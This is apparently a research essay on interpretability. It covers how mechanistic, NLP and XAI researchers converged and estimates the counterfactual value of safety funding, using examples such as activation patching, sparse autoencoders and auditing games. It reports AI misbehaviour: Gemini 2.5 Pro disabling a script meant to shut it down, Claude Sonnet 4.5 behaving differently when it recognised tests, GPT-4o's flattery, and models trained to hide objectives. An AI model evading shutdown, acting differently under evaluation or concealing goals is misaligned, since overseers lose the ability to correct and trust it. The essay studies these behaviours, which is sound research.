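The survey by Barez and colleagues is an example of the convergence it describes. Its authors include Naomi Saphra and Mor Geva from NLP, Yoshua Bengio of the safety organisation LawZero, and Sara Hooker, who led the 2019 work on testing saliency maps by retraining classifiers. But the survey treats SHAP, LIME and saliency maps only briefly, and user-facing XAI has hardly been part of this convergence.

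People who once complained about each other now speak at the same events. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the mechanistic community's critics in 2023, argued in his talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* that current methods concentrate on simple tasks and small models. The safety organisation FAR.AI dates that talk to 30 November 2025, and Nanda's talk on his team's change of direction, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to the following day.

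In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call research actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They grade actionability by how precisely the research specifies the action and how well experiments support it. Saying only that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both. They apply the same standard to research for clinicians who have to justify a diagnosis and for developers checking for backdoors.

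Interpretability researchers often fail to produce actionable work. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to the ICML 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. Researchers also use "actionable" to mean different things. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that an actionable definition of interpretability must consist of mathematical symmetries that guide model design and give researchers conditions to test. A method could meet that requirement without changing any clinician's decision.

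### DeepMind's practical turn

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team changed its standard of success. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations. They had learned little from this about whether the features were useful.

The team now starts with a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. It then picks a proxy task to measure progress towards that goal on a current model, and tries simple methods, including prompting, before complicated ones.

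Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. In alignment tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation" from the model's activations, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. The team found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The direction may also have contained concepts related to misalignment, so that removing it helped cause the misaligned behaviour, although Nanda and colleagues doubt this.

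In another case, the researchers studied a model's behaviour without examining its internals. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Nanda and colleagues say they no longer believe that examining internals is inherently more rigorous. Their new scope, which they call "mechanistic OR interpretability", covers any work that uses internals or seeks understanding.

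Some researchers disagree with this turn. In a reply to the post, one critic objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely had a predictable use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin planning only work that would be useful within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should pursue open-ended science, but think too many researchers already prefer it.

### Shared methods, different stakes

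Safety is still the goal of the new methods. Nanda and colleagues distinguish their approach from applied interpretability, which aims to solve present-day tasks. They use such tasks to check progress towards safety in future systems. They add that they would work in roughly the same way with different goals, which weakens the idea that a safety goal requires its own methods.

Academics who attend the same meetings may want something else. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written for a gathering organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, Potts (2025) could not yet name a success for interpretability in AI safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and its developers fixed it through training and a new system prompt, apparently without analysing circuits. Potts hoped interpretability would eventually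 help with safety but advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety". The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 might now count as a safety success.

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman treats the DeepMind post and the actionability paper as part of one trend. In decision theory, the value of information is how much it improves the expected result of a choice. Researchers in both programmes could use this measure and still prefer different tools.

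Suppose a bank can afford one tool for its chatbot. Plain explanations would help staff correct 200 more wrong letters a year, saving €50 each, or €10,000 in total. An auditing tool would instead raise the chance of finding a backdoor from 30% to 50%. If a missed backdoor would cost €100 million and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has one, the auditing tool is worth

$$0.001 \times 0.2 \times 100{,}000{,}000 = 20{,}000$$

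euros. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth only €2,000. Two people who agree on everything except this probability would buy different tools.

Different goals probably explain most of the split between safety research and XAI for lay users, so a shared conference is unlikely to end it. Goals explain much less of the split between mechanistic researchers and those doing the most similar work, which separate professional networks explain best. The move to language models mainly affected which tools researchers built. Different standards of evidence look more like a consequence of the split than its cause, since researchers on both sides have revised their standards within a few years and readily used each other's tests once they worked together.

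### Data that could decide the question

This conclusion depends on a handful of groups, and the effects of goals and networks are hard to separate when people's motives influence whom they meet. A study of citations over time would help, but it would have to account for the size of each field. For example, if XAI papers made up 40% of the relevant earlier literature but only 4% of the references in mechanistic papers, mechanistic researchers would be citing them a tenth as often as expected by chance.

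If the split arose because mechanistic and NLP researchers studied different models, citations between them should have risen soon after 2021. If social networks caused it, citations should rise after particular people from each group write a paper or organise a workshop together, starting among their collaborators. Some recent papers draw on both literatures. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) cites both work on relevance propagation for concepts and the 2021 framework for transformer circuits. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) cites both *AttnLRP* and *RelP*. These are isolated examples, and it matters just as much whether mechanistic papers cite XAI in return.

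Published introductions are a weak source for authors' motives, because authors write them partly to please reviewers. Applications to training programmes such as MATS would be better evidence, especially if compared with applications to XAI and NLP doctoral programmes from the same years. If applicants gave similar reasons for applying but joined different communities, their goals can't explain why.

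An experiment could test whether the two goals need different tools. Researchers would prepare some models with shortcuts like the copyright tag and others with concealed objectives, then randomly assign auditors to XAI tools, mechanistic tools or plain chat, with the same time limit. *AuditBench* provides much of what this requires, although its main comparison was between white-box and black-box tools. Separately, loan officers could try both toolkits on loan decisions. If XAI tools did best with shortcuts and loan decisions, and mechanistic tools did best with concealed objectives, the goals explanation would become much stronger. If the toolkits performed about equally on every task, researchers' preferences would look more like habit.

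The explanation based on standards of evidence needs a different test. A conference could send reviewers from both communities versions of the same manuscript, labelled "explainable AI" for half of them and "mechanistic interpretability" for the rest. The main experiment would also vary between a user study and an intervention on the neural network. If scores depended on the experiment, that would support the explanation based on standards of evidence. If they depended on the label, that would support the one based on researchers' professional networks.

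## What the split implies about the value of safety funding

Donors and companies worried about AI risk paid for much of mechanistic interpretability, and the resulting field looks quite different from user-facing XAI. This difference alone doesn't show that the money mattered, because academics might have reached the same results a year or two later without it, or developed different tools that were just as useful for finding dangerous behaviour.

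Researchers who write explanations for loan applicants had little reason to look for concealed objectives, so a funder who paid for that search may have funded work that nobody else would have done. NLP researchers already used similar methods, though, and might well have produced some of the same tools without safety funding.

### Months gained

The counterfactual value of funding is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. For a single result, a simple formula is

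$$V = m \times u \times s - d$$

Here $m$ is the number of months by which safety-motivated work brought the result forward, $u$ is the value to safety of having it one month sooner, and $s$ is the share of that gain due to the funding in question. The rest might be due to volunteers or a company's own budget. Finally, $d$ is the value of the work that the same people and money would otherwise have produced.

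The following numbers are illustrative. One grant pays for a new method of finding features in a language model, but another laboratory would have published the same method four months later. A second grant pays for an experiment on concealed objectives that nobody else would have run for another 18 months.

| | Method for finding features | Experiment on concealed objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Months gained ($m$) | 4 | 18 |
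| Value to safety of each month ($u$) | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Share due to the grant ($s$) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Work displaced ($d$) | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| **Counterfactual value ($V$)** | **−€100,000** | **€1,300,000** |

The new method may be excellent research, but on these numbers its inventors would have done more good by continuing their other work. The experiment is worth the money unless it turns out to have no use for safety, in which case $u$ is zero and the grant loses €500,000 no matter how early the result came.

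If academics would have developed a different tool for the same purpose, $u$ should include only the funded tool's advantage over theirs. The formula also omits how results build on each other, so it undervalues a tool that finds nothing itself but leads to one that does. It treats every month as equally valuable, although a method for catching deceptive models is worth little until some models are capable of serious deception.

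### Activation patching

Safety funders had no visible part in inventing activation patching, now one of the basic tools of mechanistic interpretability. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took the idea from the statistics of cause and effect. For example, a drug might give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches might also affect their health. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated individual neurons and attention heads like the aspirin, as intermediate steps between a model's input and its output.

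The researchers studied gender bias. In their example, the language model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that", so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13. The researchers then kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave selected neurons the activations they would have had with "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. In a small version of GPT-2, changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them.

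Vig and colleagues wanted a method that could show causes, because probes show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. They hoped the results would help people reduce bias. Most of them worked at universities, and they thank a Siebel Fellowship and a Harvard initiative on mind, brain and behaviour for support. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the group, complained three years later that a paper on controlling language models had ignored earlier work.

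Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, cite that study and use a similar technique to test whether a language model had learned a rule of logic. Dancing implies moving, but negation reverses the implication, so not moving implies not dancing. They swapped an internal vector between two examples and checked whether the answer changed as the rule predicts. After about 7 million swaps at one location, they found four groups of between 37 and 98 examples in which the answers changed as predicted. The dataset had 2,678 examples, so the match was only partial, but groups of this size would almost never arise by chance.

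So safety funding did not bring forward the invention of activation patching. Safety-funded researchers may still have brought forward its widespread use, since they applied it to many more behaviours and wrote the popular guides to it.

### Dictionaries of word meanings

Sparse dictionaries also reached language research before safety researchers took them up. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and in the 2010s many researchers studied fixed lists of this kind, called word vectors. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues converted these vectors into longer lists with few nonzero entries in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015). They wanted the vectors to look more like the categories linguists use, and people found the new vectors easier to interpret than the originals. *SPINE* (2017) had the same aim and discussed k-sparse autoencoders, forerunners of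 today's Top-k autoencoders, as prior work.

*Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020), written at Williams College, made each entry in the list stand for a word or grammatical concept. Three years later Templeton was the second author of Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, so at least one person brought this experience from NLP into the safety programme.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a transformer's activations. They worked at Facebook AI Research, Berkeley and New York University, and one of them, Bruno Olshausen, had helped develop sparse coding in neuroscience in the 1990s. They explain the approach with a word vector for "apple", which earlier methods can split into 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile and IT", 0.11 "organism" and other components. Inside BERT, they found a feature for "left" in the sense of "departed".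 By the fourth layer, this feature alone distinguished the verb from other uses of the word about as well as a copy of BERT trained for the task. Another feature, which nobody had been looking for, responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)".

Yun and colleagues wanted to provide a visualisation tool. They complained that probes can only confirm structures that people already expect, and safety researchers later gave much the same reason for preferring learned features. Yun and colleagues used LIME, one of the founding methods of XAI, to see which words in a sentence activated a feature. So in early 2021, a sparse dictionary for a transformer was an academic project that combined neuroscience, NLP and XAI.

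### Sparse autoencoders with safety money

The role of safety funding is much clearer in the next step. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on two small models. They were motivated by the possibility that future AI systems might deceive people in pursuit of undesirable goals, and they acknowledged safety funding. The Long Term Future Fund supported one author, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supported another, and MATS helped a third.

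They also called their approach similar to that of Yun and colleagues, and credited activation patching to Vig and colleagues. The technical change was useful but modest. Yun and colleagues had run a repeated optimisation to find the active features in each set of activations, whereas an autoencoder learns to compute them in one step.

A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so almost any university laboratory could have afforded it. Academics had also had 30 months since the work on BERT to try something similar, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of only a few attempts on trained models. The field seems to have lacked people who wanted to do this work, and grants to early-career researchers supplied some of them.

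How many months safety funding gained the field depends on whether we imagine removing only the grants or the whole safety community. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, one month after Cunningham and colleagues released their paper, and followed it with a study of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, according to the references in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026). Amodei describes the discovery as happening "in parallel with others". If only the grants had been missing, the field might have waited about a month longer for its first good results, provided that Anthropic didn't depend on earlier forum posts by Cunningham's team. If the whole safety community had been missing, Anthropic's team would probably not have existed either, and the wait could easily have been another year or two.

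No university could have done the later work on Claude 3 Sonnet without Anthropic's help, because the company keeps that model's weights private. Anthropic paid for the work, largely with investors' money. Donors can claim some credit if they helped train or persuade the people involved, but it would be wrong to count the study as the result of a grant.

### Auditing games

Auditing games are the best example of a tool that grew out of safety goals. In an experiment at Anthropic, teams looked for an objective planted in a model, and some of the teams that found it had made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei describes the experiment as practice for a future "brain scan" that would check advanced models for deception, power-seeking and more ordinary flaws.

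Academics had done related work. The wolf and husky experiment tested whether people could spot a deliberate flaw, and computer security researchers had long planted backdoors for others to detect. But training a language model to hide its objective, then asking teams to discover it, makes sense mainly to people who think a future model might hide its objective without being trained to. NLP researchers had the skills to run this kind of exercise but no particular reason to. Safety funding could therefore have brought this work forward by many months, although here too a company's own budget paid for the first experiment.

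So the general methods mostly came from academics with other motives, while the experiments on concealment came from people worried about it. Four tools are a small sample, and safety researchers have also produced general methods. Tracing the origins of other tools might give a different picture, especially for circuits, which began with a company team that described its motives as scientific.

### An estimate of academia's contribution

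A post on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to measure the academic contribution to safety as a whole. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, from 2020, estimates that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. It calculates the safety-relevant fraction of their work as

$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

$C$ is the fraction of AI research that aims at greater capabilities, and $S$ is the fraction that aims at short-term safety. $CS$ is the part of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and $SL$ is the part of short-term safety research that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI.

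With invented values of 0.9 for $C$, 0.02 for $S$, 0.01 for $CS$ and 0.3 for $SL$, the result is 0.0027 + 0.006, or 0.87%. For 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 783 people. The post then makes the deliberately harsh assumption that their work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI, which reduces the figure to 157. It compares this with a review that listed about 110 AI researchers who published safety work in 2019, most of them in or near the effective altruism movement. On these numbers, the academic contribution would be larger.

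$SL$ multiplies both terms of the estimate, so halving it halves the answer. The post therefore expresses high confidence that academia's contribution is notable but low confidence in any particular figure. It also leaves out some advantages of academia, such as experienced supervisors and influence on policy. Interpretability should be a favourable case, because the post names transparency as the most obvious overlap between capabilities, short-term safety and long-term safety. Transparency was a core part of 6 of 11 proposals for aligning advanced AI at the time.

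One commenter objected that alignment probably needs very focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will rarely help with the core problems. They guessed that the effective altruism side did about 70% of the work by value. With the invented figures above, academia's 30% would be worth about 47 people instead of 157, a discount of 94% rather than 80%. The commenter also pointed out that the post lists nine academic contributions from two decades, then names two safety results from 2019 that seemed more significant than any of them.

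The objection is too strong when applied to tools, since safety researchers still use what Vig and colleagues produced while trying to understand gender bias. It is more convincing when applied to concealed objectives, because better bias tests or word vectors would not have shown how well auditors can find them. Another commenter noted that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because many academics study animals. By the same reasoning, a large literature on language models doesn't guarantee that anyone is checking them for concealed objectives.

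The headcount is also out of date. Naomi Saphra told Transformer in 2025 that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Academics are therefore more likely to do safety work without special funding than they were in 2020, though earlier safety funding may have caused some of their interest.

### Donors, governments and customers

The best-known funding figure covers far more than interpretability. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups "navigating transformative AI", a category that includes non-profits, universities and individual researchers. The cost of a circuit paper therefore can't be calculated by dividing that total by the number of such papers. If, for illustration, 5% of the money went to interpretability, that would be about $10 million. Saphra and Wiegreffe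 put the mechanistic interpretability grants of charities linked to effective altruism in the "millions".

In 2018 Seb Farquhar counted a total of $9.09 million for AI safety, roughly what Coefficient Giving now grants for AI every month. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* points out that Farquhar's total left out everyone who worked on transparency or auditing for other reasons. The two figures also cover different categories, so the field may have grown less than they suggest, but a grant had much less competition then.

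Governments paid for research on the internals of neural networks when it promised explanations for users. DARPA's support for network dissection is the clearest example. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have shown only limited interest in alignment research. This suggests that public money would have supported some work on neurons and concepts, while the search for concealed objectives would have depended on donors or companies.

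Companies also have commercial reasons to fund interpretability. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use it for "a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations. One of his examples is mortgage assessment, where a legal duty to explain decisions can stop lenders from using an opaque model at all. Anthropic is also investing in interpretability start-ups, and aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. If customers will pay for a tool, a grant speeds up its development by fewer months than it otherwise would.

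A lender and a safety auditor want different products. When a lender refuses a loan, it needs a reason that will satisfy a court, and a counterfactual explanation that ignores the model's internals may be enough. It has little reason to pay an auditor to search the model for objectives that have never affected a loan decision. The model's developer has a stronger reason, since a scandal would be expensive, but it also has an incentive to stop looking once its customers are satisfied.

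In his essay, Amodei urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and tells competitors who dislike Anthropic's commercial plans to invest more themselves. His appeal suggests that the market was supplying less interpretability research than safety requires. But he leads a company that would benefit from interest in this research, so the essay is weak evidence about how much investment is enough.

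### Doubts about usefulness

Getting a tool two years earlier has no safety value if the tool doesn't help. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that for almost any safety purpose, a method without interpretability would probably work better. Segerie writes that if a company announced it had found deception in a language model, it would most likely have used ordinary prompting. *AuditBench* later found that black-box tools did best overall, which fits this prediction fairly well.

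Segerie is especially critical of "enumerative safety", the hope of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues call this an ambitious dream and say their work might contribute to it. Segerie argues that a feature for guns might belong to a system that helps people detect guns, and that danger usually comes from how harmless parts combine. This is a strong argument against treating such a list as a safety guarantee, but it doesn't rule out using a feature as a clue, as the *AuditBench* investigator did with the model that was sceptical of AI regulation.

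The post also provides evidence about displaced work, the last term in the formula. At the end of one AI safety training course in June 2023, 14 of 16 research projects were on interpretability. One organisation's interpretability hackathons attracted about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. Segerie thought many of these people would do more good working on other problems, such as technical questions in AI governance or ways to keep models reasoning in readable English. The last of these now looks less promising, since Lindsey reports that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. If so, looking inside them has become more useful than it seemed in 2023.

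Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, writing in AI Frontiers in May 2025, call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and want to scale down its resources. They argue that any explanation of terabytes of weights short enough for a person to grasp would leave out the unusual cases where risks often arise. One of their examples is a study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding the parts responsible for one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

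Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he has a stake in the recommendation. Because representation engineering still involves studying and changing a model's internals, they are arguing for a different kind of safety-motivated interpretability. *AxBench* gives them some support, since simple directions outperformed sparse autoencoders there.

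Interpretability could also do harm by helping companies build more capable models. Segerie mentions that studying induction heads contributed to better architectures, and that a paper on making language models run faster relied on a method very similar to the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final prediction. But that paper doesn't cite the logit lens, so the researchers may have found the method independently. As with benefits, a capability gain should count toward the grant's value mainly if it wouldn't have happened anyway, in which case it lowers $u$ and could make $u$ negative.

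In a review from October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

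METR reviewed a whole safety case, not interpretability alone. Still, its review suggests that Anthropic, one of the field's largest investors, could not yet use interpretability to settle the question safety researchers most wanted it to settle. Sceptics can reasonably take this as a sign that the value so far is low. Supporters can reply that a method that could settle the question would now be very valuable, because METR's main reason for reassurance will no longer hold once models become more capable.

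### Past grants and the next one

The grants of 2021 to 2023 probably did more by bringing people into the field than by producing tools that nobody else could have made. Academics had already published the ideas behind activation patching and sparse dictionaries, and Anthropic was about to publish its own autoencoders. But few academics were applying those ideas to large language models with safety in mind, and the newcomers did. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who criticise the newcomers for neglecting earlier work, also credit them with making interpretability popular.

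By December 2026, mechanistic interpretability has become a crowded field, and several large companies have their own teams. Saphra and Wiegreffe expected in 2024 that research on their shared questions would continue even if safety funders left. So if a grant applicant has a good idea for a general tool, somebody else will probably have it soon too.

Rearranging the formula gives the usefulness that a grant needs in order to break even:

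$$u > \frac{d}{m \times s}$$

With the earlier illustrative values of €500,000 for displaced work and 0.5 for the funding's share, a project that gains 18 months is worthwhile if each month is worth more than about €56,000 to safety. For a project that gains one month, such as another variant of the sparse autoencoder, the threshold is €1 million. The threshold is higher still if the applicants would otherwise do other valuable safety work, which is likely for people who have completed a programme like MATS.

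Safety funding is probably most valuable for work that companies and academics both have reasons to avoid. A company has little incentive to pay for an independent test that might contradict its own risk report, and an academic may find it hard to publish a careful replication or a negative result. Outside auditors also need access to a model's internals, which funding can't secure unless the developer agrees. A funder could make that agreement a condition of the grant.

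Some of the duplication between communities would be cheap to prevent. If NLP and mechanistic researchers stayed apart mainly because they didn't know each other, a funder could pay an experienced NLP researcher to check whether proposals repeat earlier work, or support joint projects like the one that brought relevance propagation into attribution patching. Any one introduction would probably achieve little, but it would also cost little. Introductions would help less with user-facing XAI, because its researchers have different goals.
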